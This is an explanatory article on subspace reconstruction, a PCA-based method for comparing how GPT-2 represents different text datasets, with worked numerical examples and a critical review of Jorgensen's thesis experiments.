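# Comparing how a transformer processes different datasets by subspace reconstruction

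## What does it mean to compare two datasets inside one transformer?

Subspace reconstruction measures how similarly a single neural network represents two collections of text. A researcher runs the first collection through the network, records the internal vectors it computes, and finds the few directions along which those vectors vary most. The researcher then runs the second collection through the same network and measures how much of the resulting vectors those directions can reconstruct. In a master's thesis at Imperial College London, *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models*, Jorgensen (2023) applied the method to GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

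Karl Pearson introduced the underlying statistical tool, principal component analysis (PCA), in 1901. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces its use on such networks back to at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used it to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

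### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network used in most current language models. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a learned table and adding information about its position. For example, "The sky is" becomes three tokens, each with its own vector. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, the smallest and largest models in the family.

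These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 48 in GPT-2 XL. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part is a small feed-forward network that transforms each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that over one layer:

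new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each token's running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Barez and colleagues take this description from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

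In a transformer, information passes from one layer to the next only through the residual stream, which is why Jorgensen made it the main object of study. Only attention moves information between tokens. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token of a prompt, so anything that vector contains about the earlier text got there through attention.

An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one place in the network. That place may be the residual stream after a layer, or the output of a single attention or MLP block before the model adds it to the stream. The choice changes what a comparison measures, because the residual stream after layer 30 holds the accumulated outputs of thirty layers, while the MLP output at layer 30 is one contribution to it.

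Layer normalisation is also a reason to care more about an activation's direction than its length. GPT-2 applies this step to a copy of the residual vector before each attention or MLP part. Jorgensen shows that it places every copy on a sphere of fixed radius, if we count its learned adjustment as part of the next operation. Two residual vectors that point the same way therefore give the next part of the network almost the same input, even if one is twice as long.

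### A dataset as a cloud of points

To make a dataset measurable, a researcher chooses one place in the model and one token position, often the last, and records the activation there for every text. Two hundred stories give two hundred activations. Each activation is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers, and together the points form a cloud. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) builds much of its material on this picture of data as a point cloud. Lengths, angles and distances follow the same formulas in 1,600 dimensions as on a sheet of paper, even though nobody can visualise that many dimensions.

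Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, and a small dataset produced four activations: (4, 3), (−4, −3), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Plotted on a graph, they form a narrow cloud that slopes upward from left to right, with two of the points close to the centre.

The mean of the cloud is its average point, here (0, 0). The variance along an axis is the typical squared distance from the mean in that direction. The usual formula gives 10.9 horizontally and 6.4 vertically. The covariance of the two coordinates measures whether they rise and fall together. Here it is 7.7, which is positive because the point far to the right is also high and the point far to the left is also low. For activations with d numbers, the covariance matrix is a d-by-d table of all the variances and covariances.

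Neither of the two axes on the paper describes this cloud well. Turning them helps. If the first axis runs along the slope, in the direction (0.8, 0.6), it captures 96% of the total variance, and the second, at right angles to it, captures the other 4%. These two directions are the cloud's principal components. In general, the first principal component is the direction with the most variance, the second is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on until the dimensions run out. (Statisticians often reserve the name for the coordinates of the data along these directions; work on language models mostly uses it for the directions.)

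Real data often compress in the same way. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, each with nine measurements. The first component, roughly the overall size of a tooth, accounts for 78.8% of the variation, and the second, an aspect of its shape, accounts for 16.7%. Plotting the teeth along these two components therefore loses less than 5% of the variation.

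Software usually finds the components by singular value decomposition (SVD). The researcher stacks the activations in a matrix with one row per text and d columns, then centres it by subtracting the mean from every row. SVD writes the centred matrix as a product of three others. One contains the principal components, which are perpendicular directions in activation space. Another contains a non-negative number for each direction, called its singular value. Squaring the singular value and dividing by one less than the number of texts gives the variance along that direction. The third matrix gives the relative positions of the texts along each direction. For the four points above, the singular values are about 7.1 and 1.4.

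SVD also works on an uncentred matrix, where it finds the directions that capture the most squared distance from zero instead of from the mean. Jolliffe and Cadima call this uncentred PCA, and complain that some fields use the name SVD only for this version. The two versions agree in the example because the mean is zero, but they can differ in a language model, so it is worth checking which one a study used.

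### Subspaces and projection

A subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by combining chosen directions. One direction gives a line, two give a plane, and k directions give a flat region with k dimensions. Orthogonal projection moves a point at right angles to the subspace, to the nearest point in it.

Let V be the matrix whose columns are the k chosen directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, and let x be an activation. The product Vᵀx gives k numbers, one for how far x extends along each direction. Multiplying those numbers by V gives the projection VVᵀx, which has as many entries as x. This projection is the reconstruction of x, and the difference between the two is what the reconstruction loses. With ten directions in GPT-2 XL, the reconstruction uses ten numbers in place of the activation's 1,600.

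Principal components are the best directions for this purpose, at least for the dataset they were computed from. Bandeira and colleagues prove that the subspace that keeps the most variance also leaves the smallest squared error. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because a centred point, its projection onto the subspace and the leftover form a right-angled triangle. The squared length of the point therefore equals the squared length of the projection plus that of the leftover. Since the point's length does not depend on the subspace, any change of subspace that increases the projection's squared length must reduce the leftover's by the same amount.

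### One dataset's directions, another's activations

To compare two datasets, a researcher first projects the activations of one (the projected dataset) onto the components of the other (the reference dataset).

Suppose we keep only the first component of the sloping cloud, the direction (0.8, 0.6), and use it to reconstruct two activations from a second dataset, (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Both have length 5, and neither is in the reference dataset. The projection of (3, 4) onto the component is (3.84, 2.88), which has length 4.8, so the reconstruction keeps almost all of the activation. The other activation, (−3, 4), is at right angles to the component, so its projection is (0, 0) and the reconstruction keeps none of it.

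The first k components of the reference dataset reconstruct it as well as any k directions can, because the researcher chose them that way. They may not reconstruct the projected dataset as well. Activations in GPT-2 XL have 1,600 dimensions, so if the researcher keeps ten components, the projected dataset's activations could lie mainly along the other 1,590 directions. If the ten components do reconstruct it well, the model is using similar directions for both datasets at that point in the network. Jorgensen suggests that a better reconstruction is also a sign that the model processes the two datasets more similarly. That is a stronger claim, because knowing where activations lie doesn't establish what the network computes from them.

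Barez and colleagues point out that variance, which PCA relies on, is a poor guide to much of the interesting information in activations, and that the features a model represents may overlap, whereas principal components have to be perpendicular. In the recent benchmarks they review, PCA did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. Part of this criticism does not apply to reconstruction, which does not need individual components to correspond to concepts. Rotating the k directions within their subspace leaves every projection onto it unchanged. The point about variance still applies, because a direction along which the reference activations barely vary will fall outside the subspace. The comparison will miss that direction even if it strongly affects the model's output.

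### Why the texts need no matching

Comparing two datasets makes sense because both pass through the same model, so their activations at any one place in the network share a coordinate system. For example, the 400th number of an activation on a fantasy story and the 400th number of an activation on a French sentence are coordinates on the same axis, and the same weights act on them afterwards.

Neuroscientists rely on a similar fact when they record the same neurons under several conditions. Each neuron supplies one axis, so the group's activity at any moment is a point in a space shared by all the conditions. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reviews studies in which the same neurons' activity occupies one subspace while an animal prepares a movement and a different subspace while it moves. This separation lets the animal plan a movement without making it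 too early.

Two separately trained models don't share axes, even if their vectors are the same size, and researchers who compare them usually give both models the same inputs and match the responses text by text. It is less clear whether different layers of one model share axes. Jorgensen declined to compare activations directly across layers because the direction representing a feature may shift from one layer to the next. The safe comparison uses activations from the same place in the same model and changes only the text.

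Under that condition, the texts in one dataset don't need to be paired with texts in the other. Once the researcher has extracted k directions from the reference dataset, its individual texts are no longer needed, and the model's activations on any other text can be projected onto those directions. Jorgensen's procedure therefore allows the two datasets to have different sizes. It can also compare datasets that have no natural pairing, such as a set of sums and a sample of web pages.

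The score can be computed even for loosely matched datasets, but it is then hard to interpret. The datasets may differ in length, punctuation or final word as well as in the property of interest, and the score does not separate the effects of these differences. Even a stray space after an equals sign changes how GPT-2's tokeniser splits a sum into tokens, so Jorgensen closely controlled the wording of the arithmetic prompts.

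Jorgensen also had GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, write short fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and then added a question or instruction to each. One asked for the story's genre in a word, another asked how likely the events were, and a third told the model to continue the story. All three ended with the same characters, so the last token was identical and any information about the genre or the question in its activation had to come through attention.

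The fantasy stories with the instruction to continue can serve as the reference dataset. Science fiction stories with the same instruction differ from it in genre, and fantasy stories with the question about genre differ from it in task. The reference directions should reconstruct the second fantasy set better if a prompt's subject matter influences GPT-2's activations more than its task does, and the science fiction set better if the task has more influence.

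## How is the reconstruction score computed?

Jorgensen sets out the method in eight steps, which amount to this:

1. Collect N₁ texts that share some feature. These form the reference dataset.
2. Run each text through the model and store its activations at one place in the network.
3. Compute a singular value decomposition and keep the k directions with the largest singular values.
4. Collect a second dataset of N₂ texts, the projected dataset.
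5. Run those texts through the same model and store their activations at the same place.
6. Project each of the new activations onto the subspace formed by the k directions.
7. Measure the length of what each projection leaves out, and divide it by the length of the original activation.
8. Take this fraction as the "reconstruction accuracy".

In step 3, the thesis decomposes a matrix Y, which it defines only for an earlier method, as XᵀX, where X holds the normalised activations. Decomposing XᵀX gives the same directions as decomposing X, in the same order, because the singular values of XᵀX are the squares of those of X. The steps do not specify whether to subtract a mean, which can change the score a great deal.

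The last two steps are more of a problem. The fraction measures what the projection leaves out, so a perfect reconstruction would have an "accuracy" of 0. Yet throughout the experiments, Jorgensen interprets higher values as more similar processing, and one figure has "errors" in its caption and "Reconstruction Accuracy" on its axis. The interpretation makes sense only if the plotted values measure what the projection keeps.

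The reconstruction score could be computed in several ways. In the earlier example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5, its projection has length 4.8, and the leftover has length 1.4. Steps 7 and 8 as written give 1.4/5 = 0.28. Subtracting that from one gives 0.72. Dividing the projection's length by the original length gives 0.96, and squaring that gives 0.92. The written procedure does not specify whether the plots show 0.72, 0.96 or 0.92, so the height of any one curve is hard to interpret.

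### The formulas

Let X now be the matrix of activations from the projected dataset, with one row per activation and d columns, and let V hold the k reference components as before, so that XV contains every activation's coordinates along them. Then:

retained share = ‖XV‖² / ‖X‖²

normalised reconstruction error = ‖X − XVVᵀ‖² / ‖X‖² = 1 − retained share

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. Its square is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the matrix, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the rows. The denominator is therefore the total squared length of the activations before projection, and the numerator is the part of that total retained after projection. The numerator is the same for XV and the full reconstruction XVVᵀ, because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, so converting k coordinates back into d preserves every length. The error equals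 one minus the retained share by Pythagoras' theorem, applied to each row and then summed.

For activations centred on their own mean, the retained share is also a ratio of variances:

retained share = trace(VᵀCV) / trace(C)

C is the covariance matrix of the projected dataset, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The numerator is the dataset's variance along the k reference directions, and the denominator is its total variance.

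The reference dataset affects the score only through V. The variances of the reference activations determine which directions are in the top k, but they aren't used after that. If the reference activations varied ten times as much along the first component, the score would stay the same. It would also stay the same if every projected activation were twice as long.

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ratio to the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights and calls it the energy-kept ratio, where "energy" means squared length.

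One minus the ratio of squared error to variance equals the retained share if the reconstruction is an orthogonal projection. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions. A sparse autoencoder does not project orthogonally, so its error can exceed the variance and make the score negative. Rebuilding activations from Google's Gemma-3 with only some of the selected directions gave a score of −8.2, meaning that the error was more than nine times the variance. Subspace reconstruction projects orthogonally, so its score is always between 0 and 1, provided that the numerator and denominator use the same centring.

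### Length or squared length?

For a single activation, the retained share is the square of the retained norm ratio, because the share compares squared lengths and the ratio compares lengths. A retained norm ratio of 0.9 therefore means a retained share of 0.81 and an error of 19% of the squared length. The leftover vector is √0.19, or about 0.44, times as long as the original activation.

If lengths are not squared, "90% retained" and "44% lost" can both correctly describe the same reconstruction. Squared lengths are easier to work with because the retained and lost fractions sum to one. Squared lengths also match the variances that principal component analysis reports. The norm ratio is the cosine of the angle between an activation and the subspace, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

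Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) use the unsquared version in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which studies why fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. They subtract the mean of the training prompts' activations from each evaluation prompt's activation and project the result onto the training prompts' principal components. The projection fraction is the length after projection divided by the length before. They compute it either with 128 components or with k set to 0.95, which in common PCA software means keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance.

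An example from model merging shows how much it matters whether a score uses length or squared length. *Model merging* combines several fine-tuned copies of a model into one. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) does this by removing from each copy's weight changes the directions that matter most to the other copies. With eight copies, this removes at most 112 of 768 dimensions, or 15%. If a copy's changes were spread evenly over all dimensions, they would lose 15% of their squared length but only 8% of their length. The changes lost an average of 22% of their length, or roughly 39% of their squared length. Comparing the 22% with the 15% would therefore greatly understate how concentrated the changes were in the removed directions.

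Squaring the average norm ratio only approximates the average retained share. Suppose projection leaves half of a dataset's activations unchanged and maps the other half to zero. The average norm ratio and the average retained share are then both 0.5, but the square of the average norm ratio is 0.25. In general, the square of the average norm ratio is a lower bound on the average retained share.

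The choice can reverse the ranking of two datasets. If every activation in another dataset keeps 45% of its squared length, that dataset has a lower average retained share than the previous one (0.45 against 0.5) but a higher average norm ratio (0.67 against 0.5). The order of two close curves in Jorgensen's plots could therefore depend on which version of the score the plots use.

### Averaging or pooling?

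A researcher can compute the retained share for each activation and average the results, or divide the total squared length of the projected activations by the total squared length of the original activations. The formula with ‖XV‖² and ‖X‖² uses the second method, which is equivalent to averaging the individual shares with each activation weighted by its squared length.

The two methods agree when all the activations have the same length. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) have retained shares of 0.92 and 0 on the direction (0.8, 0.6), and both methods give 0.46. Replacing (−3, 4) with (−6, 8), which points the same way but is twice as long, leaves the average at 0.46 but lowers the pooled share to 0.18, because the activation with a retained share of 0 now accounts for four-fifths of the total squared length.

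In language models, the difference can be much larger. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the variance of 65,705 activations that Pythia-160M, a small open model, produced on 88 articles. At each layer from 3 to 7, one principal component accounts for 91% to 93% of the centred variance. In untrained copies of the model, the figure is about 4% to 5%. If a researcher used the trained model's activations as the projected dataset, any reference subspace containing that component's direction would retain more than 90% of the variance, however badly it fitted the other directions, and any subspace perpendicular to that direction would retain less than 10%.

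Much of this concentration seems to come from differences in vector length. The first component still accounts for 64% of the variance at the end of the last layer, but 6% after the final layer normalisation, which evens out the lengths.

Before relying on a pooled score, Ognev and colleagues checked for such outliers by counting the tokens whose activations were more than eight times the median size, and found essentially none. They trained their autoencoders on an average of per-activation errors, without centring, but evaluated them with a pooled and centred score.

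Averaging is reasonable in GPT-2 because layer normalisation removes differences in length anyway. But once the data are centred, an activation close to the mean becomes a very short vector whose direction may be mostly noise. Averaging counts this activation as much as any other, while pooling gives it almost no weight. Reporting both scores takes little extra computation, and a large gap between them is a sign that a few long activations dominate the pooled score.

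### A worked example

Suppose activations have four dimensions (d = 4) and the researcher keeps two components (k = 2). Datasets A and B are centred. To keep the arithmetic simple, their principal components lie along the same four axes. A has variances of 8, 4, 1 and 1 along these axes, and B has 6, 1, 5 and 0.

A's top two components are axes 1 and 2. B's variance along these axes is 6 + 1 = 7, out of a total of 12, so projecting B onto A's components retains 7/12, or 0.58, of B's variance. The normalised reconstruction error is the remaining 0.42.

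Whether 0.58 is a low score depends on what was possible. B does not fit completely into any two dimensions. Its own top components, axes 1 and 3, capture 11/12 of its variance, and no other pair of directions can capture more. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, divide by this maximum to get the alignment index:

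alignment index = trace(VᵀCV) / (λ₁ + … + λₖ)

The λs are the k largest variances of the projected dataset along its own components. For B projected onto A, the index is 7/11, or 0.64. The index ranges from 0, when the reference directions capture none of the variance, to 1, when they capture as much as any k directions could.

Two more datasets show why the denominator matters. C has variances of 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.5 along the four axes, and D has variances of 0, 9, 1 and 0.

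| Projected dataset | Reference dataset | Retained share | Largest possible share | Alignment index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 7/12 = 0.58 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| A | B | 9/14 = 0.64 | 12/14 = 0.86 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| C | A | 7/12 = 0.58 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 7/7 = 1 |
| A | C | 12/14 = 0.86 | 12/14 = 0.86 | 12/12 = 1 |
| D | A | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/10 = 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| A | D | 5/14 = 0.36 | 12/14 = 0.86 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

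A's components retain the same share of variance in B and C, but for different reasons. In B, they leave out axis 3, which is one of B's main directions. C has the same top two components as A, so no other two directions would retain more of its variance. C's retained share is low only because its variance is spread widely across directions.

When several datasets are projected onto the components of one reference dataset, as in Jorgensen's comparisons, one may score below another because it varies in more directions rather than because it differs more from the reference. Jorgensen suggests separately projecting each dataset onto its own components to measure how well a few dimensions can approximate it. This measurement is the denominator of the alignment index.

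The index also doesn't show how much of a dataset's variance lies outside the subspace. C scores 1 even though 42% of its variance lies outside, and the comparison doesn't cover that part. It is better to report the share of variance the subspace retains alongside the index.

Ognev and colleagues make a similar adjustment. They train one autoencoder for four language models and divide its score by that of an autoencoder trained for each model alone. On average, the shared autoencoder explains 80.3% of the variance and the dedicated ones explain 83.1%, so the shared one reaches 96.6% of what they call the ceiling. Their ceiling is only the best result they obtained in training, whereas the ceiling with principal components is a proven maximum.

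### Why the direction of the comparison matters

Projecting B onto A measures how much of B's variance A's directions capture. Projecting A onto B swaps these roles, so there is no reason to expect the two scores to be equal. Averaging them would hide any difference.

The scores can differ just because one dataset's variance is spread over more directions. A and C have the same top two components, but A retains 0.86 of its variance when projected onto C's components, while C retains 0.58 on A's. The alignment index is 1 in both directions, so the whole gap comes from C's wider spread. Unequal retained shares therefore don't by themselves show that the leading directions differ.

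The gap is more informative if it remains in the alignment index. D varies almost entirely along axis 2, which is one of A's main directions, so A's components retain 0.90 of D. But A varies twice as much along axis 1 as along axis 2, and D does not vary along axis 1 at all, so D's components retain only 0.36 of A. The alignment indexes are 0.90 and 0.42, so most of the gap remains. This suggests that most of what varies in D also varies in A, but that A varies in an important way that D does not.

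In a language model, the score could depend on whether a narrow dataset is projected onto a broad one or the reverse. Prompts written to one template might vary mainly along a direction that is also important in ordinary text, while ordinary text varies along many other directions too. Projecting only the template prompts onto the subspace for ordinary text would then give a high score and make the two datasets look alike. Projecting ordinary text onto the subspace for the template prompts would give a lower score and reveal the difference.

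The two indexes for A and B are closer together, at 0.75 and 0.64. The datasets share axis 1, which holds 8 of the 12 units of variance in A's top two components but only 6 of the 11 in B's. Neither dataset's main variation lies entirely within the other's, and the difference between the indexes mostly reflects the share of each dataset's variance that lies along axis 1.

### Symmetric overlap

Researchers who want a single score for a pair of subspaces, the same in either order, usually start from principal angles. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) defines these angles one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace,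 until there are k angles.

In practice nobody needs to search for these directions. If the columns of V and W are the top k components of the two datasets, the singular values of VᵀW are the cosines of the principal angles. The subspace overlap is the average of their squares:

subspace overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k = ‖VᵀW‖² / k

Swapping the datasets transposes VᵀW, which doesn't change its singular values, so the score stays the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave out the division by k and show that when both subspaces use axes from one common set, the sum counts the axes they share. A and B share one of their two axes, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, the cosines are 1 and 0, and the overlap is 0.5.

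To see how this relates to the retained share, let aⱼ be the squared length that survives when the jth component of the projected dataset, a vector of length one, is projected onto the reference subspace. Then:

retained share = (λ₁a₁ + … + λ_d a_d) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

subspace overlap = (a₁ + … + aₖ) / k

The retained share weights each component by its variance, while the overlap counts the top k components equally and leaves out the rest. Projecting B onto A keeps axis 1 and removes axis 3, so the overlap is 0.5 even though B varies more along axis 1. A and D also have an overlap of 0.5, so the overlap does not distinguish a pair where most of one dataset's variation lies within the other's subspace (A and B) from a pair where this is true of neither dataset (A and D).

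Published versions of the score differ in ways that are easy to miss. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, averages the cosines without squaring them. For cosines of 1 and 0.6, this gives 0.8, while averaging the squares gives 0.68. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) uses only the cosine of the smallest principal angle. This gives 1 whenever two subspaces share at least one direction, as A and B do, even if they are fifty-dimensional and have only one direction in common.

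Ponkshe and colleagues allow the two subspaces to have different sizes. They choose a fraction η, keep as many directions from each dataset as it takes to reach that fraction of its squared length, and compute what they call Mode Subspace Overlap:

Mode Subspace Overlap = ‖VᵀW‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions kept for the two datasets. With η at 0.85, A and B need two directions each, and the score is 0.5 as before. With η at 0.95, A needs all four directions and B needs three. A's directions fill the whole space, so they contain all of B's, and the score rises to 1. Because the score is divided by the smaller of k₁ and k₂, it can be 1 either when the subspaces are identical or when a small one lies inside a larger one, so it helps to check k₁ and k₂ before interpreting a high score.

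Weighting directions by size can also change the results in real models. Yamagiwa and colleagues used two measures to score pairs of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention part, in GPT-2 small. Their own overlap measure treats all directions equally, while an older one from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* gives more weight to directions with large singular values. Across all pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on which connection between the heads they scored. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, it was between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop comes from looking only at extreme cases, and these scores describe weights, not activations. Still, the two measures largely identified the same heads as unrelated but differed on which pairs were most closely related, and those are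 usually the pairs a researcher wants to find.

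## What did the method show in GPT-2?

Jorgensen used subspace reconstruction in three experiments on GPT-2. One compared the effects of changing a question and changing its answer, another compared changing a story's genre and changing the instruction after it, and the third compared rewording a question and replacing it. Jorgensen plotted the results as one curve per dataset, from the first layer to the last, without error bars or a table of values. The axes give only a rough range for the scores, so the evidence is mainly which curve is higher at which layer.

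### Changing the question or the answer

For the first experiment, Jorgensen wrote a template for a short story about a father who paints, a mother who sculpts, their two children and the mother's brother, who often visits. Each character could have any of ten names. Every prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, "The name of [the mother]'s [relation] is", which GPT-2 XL had to complete with the right name. Jorgensen recorded activations only at the last token, "is".

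In the reference dataset, the relation was always "brother" and the correct answer was always "Taylor". Jorgensen projected two other datasets onto the reference dataset's components. The fixed-relation prompts always asked for the brother, whose name varied. The fixed-name prompts always had "Taylor" as the answer, but Taylor was some other relative.

The fixed-relation prompts scored higher in early layers, and the fixed-name prompts scored higher in later ones. This was true of the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Jorgensen concludes that activations in early layers depend more on the relation, and those in later layers depend more on the name the model is about to output.

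The design supports this interpretation because the relation and the answer never change within the reference dataset, so neither can cause variation among its activations. When the answer varies, as it does in the fixed-relation prompts, the activations can move in directions that the reference components leave out. The more the answer affects the activations, the more the fixed-relation prompts should lose in reconstruction. Likewise, the fixed-name prompts should lose more the more the relation affects the activations.

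Jorgensen removed every prompt about the brother from the fixed-name dataset so that it wouldn't overlap with the reference, but the thesis doesn't mention a similar step for the fixed-relation dataset. If the brother's name in that dataset was drawn evenly from the ten names, about one prompt in ten had "Taylor" as its answer, making it the same kind of prompt as those in the reference. If such prompts scored 0.9 and the other fixed-relation prompts scored 0.6, the average would be 0.63 instead of 0.6. This bias favours the fixed-relation prompts at every layer, so it might explain a narrow lead in the early layers, but it can't explain why they fall behind later. The later result is therefore more reliable.

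Another possible cause of the early lead is that the fixed-relation prompts share a nearby word with the reference prompts. The relation comes immediately before "is", so these prompts, unlike the fixed-name prompts, end with the same two words as the reference prompts. Varying an irrelevant word in the same position would have tested this explanation.

The agreement between the three plots is weaker evidence than it seems. The attention and MLP parts take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it, so a difference in one of the three will tend to appear in the others.

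All the curves fall through most of the network and rise again in the last few layers. Jorgensen attributes this pattern to the non-zero mean of GPT-2's activations, which *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes as a consistent offset from the origin. Jorgensen therefore interprets only the order of the curves.

The experiment would be hard to repeat exactly. Jorgensen does not state how many components it used. The discussion of individual prompts also mentions a cousin, who does not appear in the printed template, so the actual stories may have differed from the published version.

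Experiments that change activations and observe the effect on the output provide better evidence that the question comes first and the answer later. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied 18 models, from GPT-2 small to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave a model two prompts, each with its own story and question. While the model processed the second prompt, they replaced its residual stream at the last token in one layer with the one from the first prompt.

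The effect of a replacement depended on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, replacements before layer 13 left the model's answer to the second prompt unchanged. Replacements at layers 15 and 16 made it answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. For example, if the first prompt asked for a city and the second contained a story about Bob in Paris, the model answered "Paris" even though the second prompt had asked something else. Replacements after layer 27 made it give the first prompt's answer, with more than 80% of the usual probability.

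In the middle layers, the last token's activation carries the question but not yet the answer. Variengien and Winsor found this in every model they studied. On the story questions, the effect appeared between about 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Across all their tasks, which also included translation and code, 98 of 106 model-task pairs kept at least 70% of the normal probability for the combined answer.

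This supports the order Jorgensen inferred but casts doubt on the result for the early layers. In the first layers, replacing the last token's activation did not change which question the model answered, because later layers could still get the question from earlier tokens. An early lead for the fixed-relation prompts is therefore more likely to come from the word "brother" than from the model having already worked out the question.

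### Changing the genre or the instruction

The second experiment used stories that GPT-3.5 wrote in three genres. Jorgensen generated 200 of them with prompts such as a request for an eight-line fantasy story, using a setting that makes the output more varied. The reference dataset consisted of fantasy stories followed by the instruction to continue.

Science fiction and sports stories with the same instruction both scored higher than fantasy stories followed by the question about genre, so changing the genre lowered the score less than changing the instruction did. Jorgensen concludes that the question affects what GPT-2 XL computes more than the genre does.

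This result is stronger because the fantasy stories with the genre question probably repeated the reference stories word for word, since Jorgensen made the datasets by adding different endings to the same stories. That overlap should have raised their score, but they still scored lower than stories about sport.

However, there is no common scale for comparing a change of genre with a change of instruction. Genre may have mattered little because the stories were so similar across genres. One model wrote them all, to the same length and in response to nearly the same request. Jorgensen warns that the stories probably share other properties for this reason. The change of instruction was larger, since one ending called for more of the story and the other for a single word. The ranking might well reverse if tables of football results replaced the sports stories and "Carry on with this story" replaced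 the genre question.

The plot also omits the question about how likely the events were, so the result is based on two changes of genre and one change of question.

Position is a problem here too, because the instruction comes just before the last token and is identical in every prompt, while the signs of genre are spread over eight lines. For comparison, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, wrote 1,920 short stories covering every combination of eight emotions and eight topics. They asked three newer language models for either the topic of each story or the emotion it expressed. For every layer, they computed the squared distance between the last-token activations under the two questions, divided by the squared length of the activations under one of them.

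This ratio was between about 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and between about 0.1 and 1 in the last ones. These ranges also include results from two other text datasets and three models that take images. In one language model, OPT-2.7B, the question came before the story, so the whole story separated it from the last token. Its effect still became large in late layers. Position alone therefore doesn't explain why a question affects late activations so much, though it could explain a large effect in early layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not measure the effect of changing the topic on the same scale, so we can't tell from their results whether the question matters more than the topic.

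In another crossing in Jorgensen's plot, fantasy stories followed by the genre question initially scored higher than fantasy stories with nothing after them, but scored lower by about layer 35 of 48. Jorgensen suggests that the genre-question prompts score higher at first because, like the reference prompts, they contain a question and end with the same token. The order would then reverse as the model prepares its output, because the model has to continue the story both when nothing follows it and when an instruction to continue does. This explanation is plausible, but Jorgensen proposed it after plotting the curves, and the thesis does not test it separately.

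### Rewording the question

The third experiment kept the fantasy genre and varied what followed the story. The reference dataset used the first question in this table. The last column shows whether the prompt labeled the question and answer "Q" and "A".

| Ending | Wording | Asks for the genre | Adds "Answer in one word" | Uses Q and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre 1 (reference) | What is the genre of this story? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
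| Genre 2 | For this story, what is the genre? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genre 3 | The genre of this story is: | Yes | No | No |
| Genre 4 | What is the genre of this story? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood | How likely is it that this story could occur? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuation | Continue this story. | No | No | Yes |

Jorgensen ran the comparison in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, keeping a single component. The thesis does not give the number of components kept anywhere else in its three experiments.

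In GPT-2 small, Genre 2 scored highly at every layer. Genre 3 scored lower than the likelihood question and the instruction to continue, even though it asks for the same thing as the reference. Genre 3 also looks the least like the reference, so Jorgensen suggests that the small model relies on superficial similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2 XL, the endings were instead ordered by meaning. Genre 2 scored highest, followed by Genres 3 and 4, and then the two endings that ask for something else. Jorgensen infers that larger models may be better at recognising when differently worded tasks require similar computations, but describes the evidence as limited.

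The likelihood question makes the XL result more convincing. Like the reference, it ends with "Answer in one word", while Genres 3 and 4 do not. If shared wording near the end determined the score, the likelihood question should have scored better than both, but in the last layer of XL it did not.

But it is hard to tell from the last layer whether the model understands a question, because that layer's activation determines the next token. After a fantasy story, all four genre questions call for the same next word, probably "fantasy", and the other two endings do not. The prompts may therefore be close together because they share an answer, regardless of how the model processes the wording. Jorgensen could have checked this by adding Genre 1 to the science fiction stories and projecting the result onto the same component, which would have changed the answer while keeping the question the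 same.

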